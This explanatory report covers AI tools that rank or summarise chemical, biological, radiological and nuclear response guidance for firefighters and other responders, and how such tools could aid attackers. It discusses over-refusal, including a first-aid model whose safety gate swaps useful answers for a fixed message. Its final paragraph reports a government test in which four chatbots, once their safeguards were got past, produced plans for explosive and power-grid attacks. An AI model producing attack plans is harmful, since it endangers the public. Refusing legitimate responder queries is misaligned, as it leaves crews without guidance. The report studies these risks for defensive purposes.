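# Safeguards against misuse of AI tools that retrieve chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear response guidance

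## What response-document ranking tools do

Emergency services use the term CBRNE for incidents in which chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive hazards threaten people, such as a lorry spill or an attack on a crowd. CBRN leaves out explosives. These incidents are so rare that a firefighter or paramedic may never meet a serious one, so a crew that does has to look up what to do. Services can use search software for this, and some of it includes a language model, which is a program trained on large amounts of text that writes answers in ordinary sentences. The same software could help someone plan an attack, so whoever builds, buys or approves it has to decide which documents it holds, who may search them and what it may write.

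The people who might query such a tool vary in role and training. NACCHO, the association of American county and city health officials, assigns the significant response roles in a chemical incident to fire departments, specialist hazardous-materials ("hazmat") teams, ambulance services, hospitals and police, while local health departments handle matters such as surveillance and laboratory testing. All of them are "responders", meaning people who deal with an incident as part of their duties. Their training ranges from an afternoon to years. PSNI (2023), the police service of Northern Ireland, expects ordinary officers to recognise an incident involving chemical, biological or radiological material, begin the response and know how to call in specialists. It warns them that the type of event may be unclear in the early stages.

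That instruction is a response document, meaning a procedure, guide or data sheet for responders on how to recognise, contain or treat a hazard.

### The Emergency Response Guidebook

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Emergency Response Guidebook* (2024), or ERG, is the response document a North American crew is most likely to have in the cab. The American, Canadian and Mexican transport authorities developed it together for the first crew to reach a road or rail accident involving dangerous goods.

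Its user finds the right guide from whatever identifies the material. A tanker usually displays a four-digit identification number on a placard or an orange panel. The yellow pages list these numbers in order, with the guide for each, and the blue pages list the materials by name. Chlorine, number 1017, leads to Guide 124, one of 62 guides in the orange pages. Each guide covers materials with similar chemistry and toxicity, and has three parts. The first describes the potential hazards, starting with the main one. The second covers public safety, including protective clothing and evacuation distances. The third, on emergency response, deals with fires, spills and first aid. A crew that can see only a diamond-shaped placard matches it against a chart. If the crew cannot identify anything, it uses Guide 111.

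Materials that are toxic to breathe appear in green, and the crew also looks these up in a table of distances. The "initial isolation distance" is the radius around the spill within which the crew needs protective clothing and breathing apparatus and should consider evacuating everyone. The "protective action distance" runs downwind, and within it responders may evacuate people or keep them indoors. For a small spill (208 litres or less) of an unspecified toxic compressed gas, the isolation distance is 150 metres. The protective action distance is 1.0 kilometre by day but 3.9 kilometres by night, because calmer night air disperses the vapour less.

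The Emergency Response Guidebook (ERG) lists its own limits. It contains no information on the physical or chemical properties of the goods, its flowchart does not apply when more than one dangerous material is involved, and it is no substitute for training. A crew that needs more information is supposed to telephone for it. At *CANUTEC*, Transport Canada's national emergency centre, human advisers have access to over two million safety data sheets and can send technical details, such as toxicity and dangerous combinations of substances, to the scene. But Burke (2024) writes in *2024 Emergency Response Guidebook*, an article for the fire-service press, that a hazmat team might be hours away and that the ERG might be some responders' only resource.

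According to the *Emergency Response Guidebook (ERG)* page of PHMSA, the U.S. Department of Transportation agency that regulates hazardous cargo, more than 18 million free copies have been distributed, with the aim of putting one in every public emergency vehicle. The public can buy the book, and it is also available as a PDF, a website and a mobile app.

Information or a tool is dual-use if it can serve both protection and harm. The ERG's distances are a mild case. A crew needs them to know whom to move, but the same figures also show roughly how far a release can reach. The three governments have accepted that risk for this book. More specialised documents often circulate less freely, and a tool that searches them raises the same problem. Responders are aware of this. PHMSA's *Hazardous Materials Roundtable* (2026) covers a June 2026 meeting of 49 officials, responders and industry representatives,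 where participants discussed AI as an aid to their own decisions and, in the same session, as a possible aid to people making weapons of mass destruction.

### ROCSAFE, from drone to document list

The ERG's indexes help a crew that knows a substance's name or identification number, but crews often know neither. *ChEmREF* (2025), a benchmark of language models in chemical emergencies, notes that responders must draw inferences from container labels, victims' symptoms and their surroundings, and treats finding the right part of the ERG quickly and accurately as a major challenge in itself. A large service will also hold many documents besides the ERG. To address these problems, ranking tools order response documents by their relevance to an incident or a question.

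ROCSAFE (Remotely Operated CBRNE Scene Assessment and Forensic Examination) is a useful system to study because its makers published the design. According to the University of Galway's page *Remotely Operated CBRNe Scene Assessment & Forensic Examination*, its purpose is to keep crime scene investigators out of dangerous places while they identify the threat and gather evidence. Document search was one of several components, and it differs from an ordinary search box in where its search terms come from.

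The process begins with drones, as *A Virtual Environment with Multi-Robot Navigation, Analytics, and Decision Support* (Smyth, Fennell and colleagues, 2018) describes. An operator marks out a rectangle by its four corner coordinates, and the software turns it into a grid of points. The drones divide the points between them, each choosing unvisited points that keep its journey short, and take photographs at every stop. They send the images to a central hub, where a neural network trained to detect objects labels what it finds. A companion paper, *A Virtual Testbed for Critical Incident Investigation* (Smyth, Abinesh and colleagues, 2018), shows the network detecting a train and a truck.

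A probabilistic model then uses the labels, the sensor readings and reports from the scene commander to estimate how likely each broad type of threat is (chemical, biological, or radiation and nuclear). It also considers specific substances. The broad types don't include explosives, although the project's name does. Smyth and colleagues illustrate the reasoning with three pieces of evidence. First, a responder finds signs of radiation with a hand-held instrument. Drone photographs then show damaged vegetation in the same area and elsewhere, which either radiation or a chemical could have caused. Finally, a drone with a radiation sensor flies low and locates a source.

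In an example with invented figures, the model starts with radiation, chemicals and a biological agent equally likely. The hand-held reading is three times as probable under radiation as under either alternative, so radiation rises from 33% to 60% and the others fall to 20% each. Damaged vegetation is equally probable under radiation and chemicals but a fifth as probable under a biological agent. This lowers the biological explanation to about 5% and raises radiation to 71%, while the odds between radiation and chemicals stay at three to one. The low-level sensor reading is eighteen times as probable under radiation as under either alternative, which raises radiation to about 98%.

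The central software then searches a store of standard operating procedures and guidance documents for keywords from the object detector, the probabilistic model and the investigators. It ranks the results using Elastic Search, a widely used search engine, and a list of CBRNE synonyms that the team had prepared. When new information comes in, it ranks the documents again.

The list on the commander's screen can therefore change without anyone typing. This is useful to someone busy running a scene, but it also means that a mislabelled photograph can move the wrong procedure up the list. The team tested the system in a game-engine simulation of a train carrying radioactive material through the countryside, and left real-world testing for later. The two demonstration papers show that the parts work together, but neither reports how often the right procedure ranked first, which a fire service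 would want to know before buying.

### How the ranking works

The ranking formula in ROCSAFE is TF-IDF, short for "term frequency–inverse document frequency". It combines two observations about words. A document that uses a search word often is probably about that word, and a word that turns up in nearly every document is a poor guide to any of them. In its basic form the score of a document is a sum over the search words:

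score = sum of (times the word occurs in the document) × ln(total documents ÷ documents containing the word)

The natural logarithm, ln, gives a rare word a large weight and a word found in every document a weight of zero.

An invented fire and rescue service, "the example service", illustrates the effect. It has 4,000 users and 1,000 response documents. Each document has a sensitivity tier that sets who may see it, with 700 labelled open, 250 responder and 50 specialist. A crew searches for "chlorine leak". The word "leak" is in 500 of the documents, so its weight is ln 2, or 0.69. "Chlorine" is in only 20, which gives it a weight of ln 50, or 3.91.

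Document A, a general procedure for leaks, contains "leak" four times and "chlorine" once, so it scores 4 × 0.69 + 1 × 3.91 = 6.7. Document B, a chlorine procedure, contains "leak" once and "chlorine" three times, so it scores 1 × 0.69 + 3 × 3.91 = 12.4. Document B ranks first, even though the search words appear four times in it and five times in A, because "chlorine" is the rarer word and has a higher weight.

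Document C is a supplier's data sheet that identifies chlorine only by its transport number, UN 1017, which appears three times. The word "leak" appears once. The sheet may be as useful to a responder as Document B, but it scores 0.7 and ranks last because the formula matches strings of letters and the sheet doesn't contain the word "chlorine".

A synonym list fixes this by counting "UN 1017" as an occurrence of "chlorine". If ten documents use only the number, the two terms together appear in 30 documents instead of 20, and the weight drops slightly, to ln(1,000 ÷ 30), or 3.51.

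| Document | "leak" | "chlorine" | "UN 1017" | Score without synonyms | Score with synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, general leak procedure | 4 | 1 | 0 | 6.7 | 6.3 |
| B, chlorine procedure | 1 | 3 | 0 | 12.4 | 11.2 |
| C, supplier's data sheet | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.7 | 11.2 |

Documents B and C now tie. The synonym list needs care, though. If somebody added "gas" as a synonym for chlorine, and the enlarged group then covered 400 documents, its weight would fall to 0.92 and the tool would barely distinguish a chlorine procedure from one about a domestic boiler. A good list also takes a lot of work. According to *Hazmat Response* (2014), from the Georgia Tech Research Institute, the institute's reference program Chemical Companion covered more than 550 chemicals under 3,838 synonyms, about seven names for each.

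Re-ranking repeats the same calculation with updated keywords. Suppose the example service's crew is at a derailment and the first keywords are "train", which is in 100 documents and has a weight of 2.30, and "leak". A rail spill procedure that uses "train" five times and "leak" twice scores 12.9. A procedure for radioactive cargo that uses "train" once and "radiation" six times scores 2.3, and nobody sees it. A sensor reading then adds the keyword "radiation", which is in 40 documents and has a weight of 3.22. The radioactive cargo procedure's score rises to 21.6, while the rail spill procedure's stays at 12.9.

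Working search engines refine the sum, usually by giving less credit for each further repetition of a word and correcting for length, so that a 300-page manual does not rank first just because it is long. The inputs are still only the search words and the documents, not the searcher's identity. Unless another part of the system intervenes, a specialist document with the right words ranks as high for a trainee as for a hazmat officer.

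### Embeddings and written answers

Keyword search, even with synonyms, works only if someone anticipated the words a caller would use. A caller who reports "yellowish cloud by the pool, everyone coughing" has mentioned neither chlorine nor a leak. Newer search tools handle this with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a trained model assigns to pieces of text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The tool computes an embedding for each stored passage and for the question, then returns the passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's.

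A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers, treated as arrows from a common origin. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. The caller's sentence is (0.6, 0.8), a passage on chlorine exposure is (0.8, 0.6) and a passage on pool rescues is (1, 0). Each arrow has length 1, so the cosine is the sum of the products of matching numbers. This gives 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 for the chlorine passage and 0.60 + 0 = 0.60 for the rescue passage. The chlorine passage ranks first although it shares no important word with the caller's sentence.

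Embedding rankings are harder to explain than TF-IDF rankings, where anyone can count the words and see why a document came first. Embeddings can also fail to distinguish things that a responder must keep apart, such as two substances with similar names and opposite instructions about water. Many search systems therefore run both methods and merge the results.

The systems described so far return documents to the user. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds a stage in which a language model writes an answer from the documents the search has found. The service first cuts its documents into passages and stores an embedding for each. When a user asks a question, the search selects a handful of passages. The software then gives the model the question and these passages, usually with an instruction to rely on the passages when answering.

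*SafeMate* (2025), a prototype assistant for emergency guidance, follows this pattern. It draws on material from official bodies such as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Federal Emergency Management Agency, and cites the originals for the user. It organises long documents with a method called RAPTOR, which groups similar passages, summarises each group, then repeats the process on the summaries to build a tree with details at the bottom and overviews at the top. The search can match a question to either level. The "source" that reaches the answering model may therefore be a machine-written summary of several passages, in wording that no official approved.

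A responder who gets a list of documents still has to open one and read it, which takes time, but the text is what the service approved, with the warnings in place. An answer written by a model saves that reading, but it can omit a warning or combine two procedures that should be kept separate. How often models make such errors in chemical emergencies bears on what responders need from the tool. The choice of design also matters for misuse, because a ranking tool can return only what is in its documents, as written, whereas a model can combine passages from several documents, fit the result to the question and add information from its training.

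### Tools that list documents

PEERS, a 36-month EU project that began in November 2022, set out to give Europe's CBRNE practitioners a common place for standards and good-practice guides. The team launched a first (alpha) version in September 2023 and planned a second for the third quarter of 2024, according to *PracticE Ecosystem for standaRdS*, a progress report on CORDIS, the European Commission's register of research results. In October 2023, the Commission directed the team to focus on CBRNE before expanding to other disasters.

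The PEERS knowledge pages look more like a library catalogue than like ROCSAFE, with entries grouped under headings such as operational practice, policy and standard. The PEERS (2025) catalogue includes NATO's 2014 guidelines for first responders to a CBRN incident and British fire-service guidance from 2012 on operational risk information. The same site hosts the Northern Irish police instruction. The project's public descriptions mention catalogues and dashboards, but not reordering documents as an incident develops.

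PEERS does, however, give some readers more access than others. Its team had to set these limits for a fairly modest catalogue, before any language model was involved. According to a notice on the site, the team built PEERS for CBRNE practitioners in EU countries and specially granted them access, and general visitors cannot see some of the content. Other parts are open, including the PEERS (2023) dataset of organisations, standards and products, which can be downloaded in five file formats.

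Most of the tools that US responders are known to use simply look up information. Daily Dispatch's *How technology helped Dubuque fire department respond to hazardous train derailment* describes AskRail, a rail industry app that gives more than two million first responders information on hazardous rail cargo. It answers a narrow question from a database and does little ranking. Chemical Companion also began as a lookup tool, replacing a dozen or more reference books. GTRI reported that by 2014 it had over 1,200 active accounts and had grown into a set of calculators and questionnaires that recommended, for instance, which breathing apparatus to wear. Software can therefore move from supplying information to giving advice without a language model.

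The clearest case for ranking is CHEMM, a US government website on the medical management of chemical emergencies, which the National Library of Medicine built as a reference for first responders. HMP Global's *CHEMM* (2026), the programme entry for a conference session that October, says the site "hasn't been useful to first responders" because it was poorly suited to the field and offered too much undifferentiated material. The information was already available for free, but responders could not find the right piece of it fast enough. A team under the US health department's biomedical research agency spent about a year revising the site.

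### Tools that write answers

Evidence on the second kind of tool is thinner, and much of it concerns prototypes. STBERNARD, another EU project, goes further than RAG. JOANNEUM RESEARCH, the Austrian institute responsible for this part of the work, describes an AI-based tool that creates deployment procedures for first responders in CBRNE incidents. It has one module for live operations and a game-based module for training. The institute's description does not specify the method, so it is unclear whether a language model writes the procedures.

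With a document list, a service can approve every procedure before the incident. If software composes the procedure during the incident, the service has to either approve the software itself or have somebody at the scene judge the output under time pressure. *SysTem for SAFE Biological chEmical Radiological and Nuclear Assessment, Rescue and Decontamination*, CORDIS's progress report on STBERNARD's first year (September 2023 to August 2024), describes the team collecting existing procedures and accident data and drawing up ten scenarios, with the procedure generator still to be developed and validated.

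One tool from outside the CBRNE field has been tried in conditions closer to real use. Slides from MHSRS, the US military's health research symposium, describe FC-GPT, a language-model assistant for treating casualties. Its developers took it to a rural training course for police in California, in work they submitted for publication in 2026. It ran while responders gave first aid in an exercise at a site with no mobile coverage. This matters for safeguards because a tool working offline cannot check a user's identity with a central server. However, the trial was informal, and a casualty-care assistant draws on less sensitive material than a CBRNE one would.

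*Emergency Management of Tomorrow Research* (Barr, Lesperance and colleagues, 2025), a US national laboratory's report to the Department of Homeland Security, profiles RAG as a promising technology for making a model's answers more accurate. It describes emergency management as "primed for innovation", which suggests that most of the development is still to come.

Responders already seem to be using AI tools. PHMSA reports that participants at the June 2026 roundtable discussed the growing use of these tools to analyse data, manage information and get "decision support". They worried about unverified output being used in operational decisions, and wanted responders to be trained to check it, on the principle of "trust but verify". The meeting report is fair evidence that AI tools have reached the hazmat community, but much weaker evidence of how many crews rely on them at a scene, or for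 what. "Decision support" could mean a ranked list of approved procedures or a new paragraph written by a chatbot.

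## What responders need from the tool

Safeguards against misuse withhold, delay or change what a tool returns, and any of these can also harm a legitimate user. A service therefore has to decide what the tool must still do when every safeguard is on. Responders need the current version of the right document, with correct numbers, near the top of the list within seconds, even when the network fails.

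### Injuries from missing guidance

On 17 April 2013, ammonium nitrate exploded during a fire at a fertiliser store in West, Texas. The explosion killed 12 emergency responders and three members of the public and injured more than 260 people, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (2016). The volunteer firefighters did not know about the explosion hazard. The Synergist (2016), a magazine for workplace-health specialists, reports the Board's finding that lessons from earlier ammonium nitrate incidents had not effectively reached responders in places that store the chemical.

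The written guidance was also inconsistent. ISHN, a workplace-safety magazine, reports that the National Fire Protection Association, which publishes American fire standards, recommended evacuating from ammonium nitrate fires of "massive and uncontrollable proportions", while the ERG suggested fighting even large ones. A search tool could have returned a relevant, current ERG page and still sent the crew towards the fire. The crew also had little time to compare documents. Fire Engineering's *The Emergency Response Guidebook (ERG)*, a sharply critical trade-press article, says they arrived only 12 minutes before the blast. Better search might not have saved anyone, because people who do not suspect an explosion hazard have little reason to look for one.

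When a freight train carrying hazardous chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in February 2023, information about the cargo was slow to reach the crews. NewsNation's *Key details traveled slowly during Ohio derailment response* reports that the AskRail app might have given it to them sooner, but that responders did not have access, which requires special permissions. The federal accident investigation found that one neighbouring team did have access. The permissions, which exist to keep cargo data from the wrong people, probably kept it from some responders who needed it.

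A refusal leaves a crew in much the same position as a missing document. Over-refusal, in which a tool turns down a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one, is therefore a safety problem as well as a nuisance. *HandsOnAid* (Salvi, Muna and Mushfique, 2026) measured a similar problem in a small first-aid model that runs on a phone. Its "safety gate" is a second pass in which the model labels its own answer safe or unsafe. If the label is "unsafe", the software replaces the answer with a fixed message telling the user to keep the person still, watch their breathing and give no food, drink or medication.

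Four larger language models then scored the answers to 41 emergency questions from 0 to 5. The gate reduced the number of answers that all four judges flagged as dangerous from four to two, but the number flagged by at least one judge stayed at nine. The average score was 2.34 without the gate and 2.32 with it. Under the scoring rules, the fixed message could earn at most 2 because it leaves out treatment that the person still needs to know about, such as a tourniquet for a severe bleed.

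### ChEmREF and answers from memory

*ChEmREF* provides the most direct evidence on whether language models know chemical-response guidance. It covers 1,035 hazardous chemicals from the ERG. Researchers at the University of Southern California created it and gave six models three kinds of task. The models had no documents to search, so they answered from what they had learned in training.

| Model | Everyday names and identifiers | Response recommendations | Exam questions | Mean relative error in numbers |
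|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68.0% | 52.7% | 63.9% | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1 | 67.3% | 50.7% | 60.0% | 5.1 |
| Med42 (medical) | 61.9% | 50.8% | 58.0% | 3.7 |
| Phi-3 | 60.0% | 42.7% | 49.0% | 3.8 |
| ChemLLM (chemistry) | 56.8% | 46.3% | 47.3% | 120.0 |
| Phi-4 | 48.7% | 25.2% | 60.0% | 2.8 |

In the first task, the models translated between different ways of naming 100 of the chemicals, and only an exact match counted. GPT-4o scored 92.4% when both names were formal, such as a molecular formula and a systematic chemical name. Its score fell to 68.0% on translations to or from the common name, including those that involved the four-digit transport number. Most models had particular trouble with the transport numbers, which are what a crew reads off a tanker.

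The second task used 2,400 queries to ask for recommendations on fire, health hazards, public safety, protective clothing, spills and first aid. Another language model compared each answer with the ERG and gave it 0, 0.5 or 1. GPT-4o scored 52.7%, but the share of its answers that were fully correct was lower, because an answer with the right outline and a serious gap earned half a point. One typical gap was recommending protective equipment without mentioning gloves or eye protection. GPT-4o also tended to write too much. When asked only about the fire and explosion hazards of one substance, it added advice on evacuation and protective equipment but left out the ERG's warning that heated containers may explode.

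These grades are less reliable than they look. A member of the team, an emergency medical technician with hazmat training, checked a sample of 96 responses and agreed with the automatic judge on 76.0% of GPT-4o's and 94.8% of Phi-4's. But Phi-4 had the lowest score in the full results, 25.2%, while in the sample it averaged 84.4% from the technician and 86.5% from the judge. *ChEmREF* does not explain the gap. It is safer to conclude that the models often left things out than to rely on the exact percentages or their ranking.

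The third task used 865 multiple-choice questions from 46 public quizzes for people who handle or respond to hazardous materials. GPT-4o again did best. The six models averaged 75.6% accuracy on hazard communication and workplace safety but 46.5% on CBRN and chemical safety, though that category had only three quizzes.

### Errors in distances and other numbers

The models did worst on numbers. Where the ERG gives a figure, such as an evacuation distance or a waiting time, they produced a figure of the right kind in only 20% of cases. The error scores in the table cover only answers that included a usable number.

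*ChEmREF* calculates the relative error of each figure and then takes the mean:

relative error = |correct value − model's value| ÷ correct value

If the correct isolation distance is 150 metres, a model that answers 450 metres has a relative error of 2.0 (300 ÷ 150), which was GPT-4o's average. ChemLLM's average of 120 would correspond to an answer of more than 18 kilometres, and a manual check confirmed that it tended to overestimate. Following such advice would mean evacuating whole districts and pulling crews away from people they could have helped.

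Relative error is poor at showing when a distance is too short. If the correct distance is 150 metres and a model answers 15, the relative error is only 0.9, and no underestimate can score worse than 1 because a distance cannot fall below zero. An answer that puts a crew inside the danger area can therefore count as a smaller error than one that keeps it too far back. A service testing its own tool should count distances that are too short separately.

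### Newer models

All six models are old (GPT-4o came out in 2024), and nobody appears to have published a rerun of the benchmark with 2026 models, which would probably do much better on the exam questions. The closest recent results come from medicine. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three newer models on patients' questions about respiratory health. Of the 150 answers from each model, 88.0% were clinically acceptable for ChatGPT-5.5, 81.3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 74.0% for Grok 4.1. Major safety errors appeared in 3.3%, 6.0% and 10.0% respectively. These figures do not transfer to a chemical spill, because the subject is different and the questions came from the patient's side, but they suggest that dangerous errors have become uncommon and still occur.

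For a ranking tool, which shows distances as printed, what matters is whether it finds the right page.

### Precision and recall

Two measures describe how well a search finds the relevant documents. Both look at the first k results, where k is however many a user is likely to read, often five:

precision at k = relevant documents in the first k ÷ k

recall at k = relevant documents in the first k ÷ all relevant documents in the store

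Precision is the share of search results that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant documents that the search finds. *HARNESS* (Das, Wiggins and colleagues, 2025) reports both for a system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. Staff planning hazardous work submit their plan, and the system searches 65,107 safety and incident documents for relevant past events. The top five results from the best version had a precision of 0.92 and a recall of 0.24.

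The recall of 0.24 is low mostly because it counts only five results. A precision of 0.92 means that on average 4.6 of the five were relevant. If those 4.6 were 24% of all the relevant documents, there were about 19 per plan. Even if all five results had been relevant, recall could not have been much above 0.26. Five relevant results may be enough for someone collecting examples of past accidents.

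The test covered only five work plans, with five results scored for each. The top score of 0.92 means that 23 of the 25 results were relevant. A version that searched with only the plan's title came second at 0.88, or 22 of 25, just one document fewer. Reviewers judged at most 25 documents per plan, all found by at least one version of the search. Any relevant document that every version missed would not have been counted, so true recall may be lower.

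At an incident, recall usually matters more than precision. A firefighter can recognise an irrelevant result and skip it in a few seconds, but has no way to notice a document that is not there. Even recall can mislead, though, because it treats all relevant documents as equally important. Suppose six of the example service's documents bear on a particular spill, and one of them warns against using water:

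| | Relevant documents in first five | Includes the water warning | Precision at five | Recall at five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 5 | No | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Tool B | 3 | Yes | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Tool A scores better on both measures, but a crew would be safer with Tool B. To detect this problem, experts can mark the critical documents for each query before the test, and the service can then measure recall for those documents alone. On this measure, Tool A scores 0 and Tool B scores 1.

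Such a test needs far more than five queries. If a tool finds the critical document for all n representative queries, its miss rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n) at the 95% confidence level. This upper limit is 45% for five queries and falls to 1% after about 300 queries without a miss.

Written answers need a separate test for omissions. When Das and colleagues had GPT-4 grade 20 of their system's written reports, the reports scored 5 out of 5 for accuracy but 3 for completeness. One model's grading of another's output is weak evidence, but the pattern is plausible because an answer can accurately reflect the sources it uses and still leave out others.

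### Stale documents and ambiguous words

The best account of failures in daily use comes from outside the emergency services. *AI-Assisted Knowledge Access for Legacy Enterprise Asset Management in Energy Operations* (Mercier, de Costa and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at Ontario Power Generation, a Canadian utility, of an assistant that searches manuals, database descriptions and internal procedures, then writes an answer with links. On 30 test questions, its precision at five (the share of the top five results that are relevant) was 0.72, against 0.56 for the staff's usual manual search. The median time for a task fell from 14.2 minutes to 8.3. Only nine people took part in the timed tasks, and none of the improvements the team tested for significance was statistically significant.

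The remaining failures had four causes. All of them could easily arise in a collection of response documents, although the examples below are extrapolations from the utility's experience.

Outdated procedures no longer matched the way people worked, and ranking search results does not filter them out. If a revised procedure differs from the old one only in an evacuation distance, both versions contain the same search words equally often and get identical TF-IDF scores. To address the problem, the utility loaded updated documents into a separate test copy, ran a fixed set of questions against it, and released the update only if the results passed. Somebody still has to withdraw the old version. Even the newest edition may lag behind the evidence, as Fire Engineering complained about the ERG after the West explosion.

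To handle terms with several meanings within the same organisation, Mercier and colleagues standardised the vocabulary across their documents and had the assistant either ask what the user meant or offer alternatives with sources. In an emergency service, "isolation" could mean keeping people away from a spill, separating an infectious patient or shutting off a pipe. Asking takes time at an incident, so a list of the likely meanings may work better there.

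Vague queries, such as the utility's example "Help with this screen", gave the search too little information. A firefighter's "chemical spill, what now" is similarly vague. The team responded by prompting users for more detail. The ERG has Guide 111 for crews that cannot identify the material, and a search tool could likewise fall back on a general procedure.

At the utility, near-duplicate codes for software screens led to the wrong item. Transport numbers carry the same risk with worse consequences, since 1017 is chlorine, which does not burn, and 1016 is carbon monoxide, which does. A tool should therefore match identification numbers exactly, not by embedding, and display the substance's name so that the user can spot a typing error.

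### Speed and lost networks

Mercier and colleagues also timed each stage. Finding the documents took a median of 0.9 seconds, and 95% of searches finished within 1.8 seconds. A complete written answer took a median of 8.3 seconds, and 95% were ready within 14.8 seconds. Most of that time went to the model's writing. A tool that shows the ranked documents first and adds the written answer when it is ready lets the crew start reading almost at once. Any check that runs before the list appears makes the crew wait longer for it.

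A phone can run an AI tool without a network. In Salvi and colleagues' test, a phone with its connections switched off displayed the first words of an answer after 6.9 seconds and finished after 14.9. But the answers were poor, and even the best version averaged only 2.51 out of 5. That version used retrieval, but the gain over the same model without retrieval was too small to confirm. The documents it searched were its own training examples, which lacked many of the details in the medical guidelines. Only three of the 4,441 training answers gave the standard ratio of chest compressions to breaths.

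Retrieval helped more in *Pocket RAG* (2026), another offline first-aid system, which answered 200 multiple-choice questions based on World Health Organization material on psychological first aid. Adding retrieval and a second ranking step raised one small model's accuracy from 89% to 97% and another's from 31% to 57%. The two experiments are not directly comparable, because choosing an answer is easier than writing instructions. Still, good documents seem to matter at least as much for a small model as for a large one, and an offline tool has to store them on the device.

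### Requirements a service can measure

The example service could write its requirements as follows, with illustrative thresholds. It would run each test for every role that uses the tool, first without the safeguards and then with them, to see any loss the safeguards cause.

- **Critical documents:** In 300 realistic queries, including vague ones and misspellings, every document that experts have marked as critical appears in the first five results.
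- **Speed:** The ranked list appears within two seconds in 95% of searches, including any identity or safety checks.
- **Current versions:** No withdrawn document appears in any result. Devices replace old copies within 24 hours of reconnecting, and every result shows its version date.
- **Numbers:** Every figure in a written answer matches the source document in value, unit and conditions, such as day or night. The service counts distances that are too short separately.
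- **Network failure:** The tool passes the same tests with the device's connections switched off.
- **Refusals:** The service records every legitimate query that the tool refuses, and how long the user then takes to reach the document by another route, such as an emergency override.

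## How the same tool could help someone planning harm

A tool that quickly finds the right document for a responder will do the same for anyone else who can log in. How much an attacker would gain depends on what the documents contain and how easily they could find the same information elsewhere.

### Protective and dual-use content

Some response guidance reduces the harm an attack does and offers very little to someone planning one. Examples include first aid for burns, instructions for washing a contaminated casualty and advice to stay indoors.

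Other guidance is useful to responders because it describes weaknesses. A fire service's plan for a chemical works may show which parts of the site would be most dangerous if they failed. A manual for protective equipment has to state what the equipment does not protect against, because a crew that overestimates a mask may die. The same facts could help an attacker choose a target or get past a precaution. Guidance of both kinds, such as first aid instructions and a site's weak points, often appears in the same document.

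*Mapping the Risks* (2004), a study by the American research organisation RAND, helps to show which facts are sensitive, although it covered public maps and location data rather than response documents. RAND found that information for choosing a target is abundant, because sources ranging from road maps to safety markers show where large sites are. Detailed, current information for planning an attack, such as a site's internal layout or security practices, is much scarcer. Emergency services hold some of this information, because a crew entering a burning chemical works needs to know what is inside.

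### Revealing, finding and combining

A tool can help an attacker most directly by revealing a restricted document. If the example service's tool ignored sensitivity tiers, all 4,000 users could read its 50 specialist documents, and so could anyone who stole one of their passwords. An attacker with this access would gain all the information in those documents that isn't public.

A tool can also make an open document quicker to find. The clutter that made CHEMM hard for responders to use presumably also slowed down people planning harm, and a better search removes that obstacle for both groups. RAND noted that users could search some federal databases by postcode or type of industry, while others required a site's name or address. Searching by postcode or industry lets someone with no target in mind look for places that meet a criterion. A ranking tool that accepts free text may allow this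 too.

A tool that writes answers can combine several documents into a plan. None of the documents needs to be sensitive by itself, so an access rule that checks them one at a time would not catch the problem.

### RAND's three tests

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials had to decide quickly, and with little guidance from above, which public information to withdraw. RAND proposed three tests, to be applied in order. The first is usefulness, or whether the information would help someone select a target or plan an attack. The second is uniqueness. If an attacker could get the same information elsewhere or by visiting the site, restricting it achieves little apart from a false sense of security. For information that is both useful and hard to get elsewhere, the third test is whether the security gained by restricting it outweighs the loss to legitimate users.

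RAND searched more than 5,000 federal websites and picked out 629 datasets that looked likely to contain sensitive information about important sites. Fewer than 6% (at most 37) appeared useful to an attacker, and fewer than 1% (at most six) appeared both useful and unique. RAND found none that an attacker would have needed. Because RAND had picked datasets that looked sensitive, the share of useful datasets among all federal data was probably even lower. But RAND was careful not to conclude that public data gave attackers no benefit.

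One RAND case study covers the Toxics Release Inventory, which is similar to response documents. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) compiles the inventory from reports that American law requires industrial sites to file on the toxic chemicals they release. RAND looked at the entry for a petrochemical plant at Marcus Hook, Pennsylvania. The entry was too general and too dated to be much use in planning an attack. State agencies and environmental groups published similar information, and a security magazine had printed details that were potentially more useful. Withdrawing the inventory would have kept little from an attacker and made it harder for local people to prepare for a spill.

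The tests give different results for two types of response document, a page of the ERG and a fire service's plan for a particular chemical works:

| Test | ERG page for a toxic gas | Plan for a named chemical works |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Low. It names no site, though its distances show roughly how far a release can reach. | High. It describes the internal layout and the weak points. |
| Uniqueness | None. It is free in print, online and as an app. | High for internal details, low for anything visible from the road or the air. |
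| Security gained by restriction | Almost none | Probably substantial |
| Loss from restriction | Large, because any crew may need it first | Smaller, but it falls on crews on their way to the site |
| Result | Leave open | Restrict, with quick access for crews that might attend |

The last row of the site plan is the difficult one because those crews may come from a neighbouring service and may not have permission to see the plan. Permissions probably also kept some responders at East Palestine from seeing cargo data. RAND made the same point more generally in its list of the benefits of public data, noting that local responders need current, detailed information they can share with surrounding areas.

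The three tests also have a gap that has grown since 2004. RAND examined datasets one at a time and, for lack of time, did not consider what new information someone might create by combining sources. It acknowledged that an attacker skilled at this could learn more from the sources together than separately. The uniqueness test also barely accounts for the effort needed to get information. Officials thought it worth slowing access to the EPA's worst-case analyses of chemical accidents, even though they were public. People could read them in official reading rooms but not on the internet, where access would have been easy and anonymous.

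### GAO's test of four chatbots

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal matters for the US Congress, has since tested what happens when software does the combining. In spring 2026, its investigators covertly asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for help planning attacks. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO-27-108814), released on 18 November 2026, reports that they overcame the safeguards of all four. Two of the chatbots produced plans for a mass-casualty attack with an explosive device, and two produced plans for attacking the power grid. Each took less than 12 hours, and the plans included targets, timing and methods.

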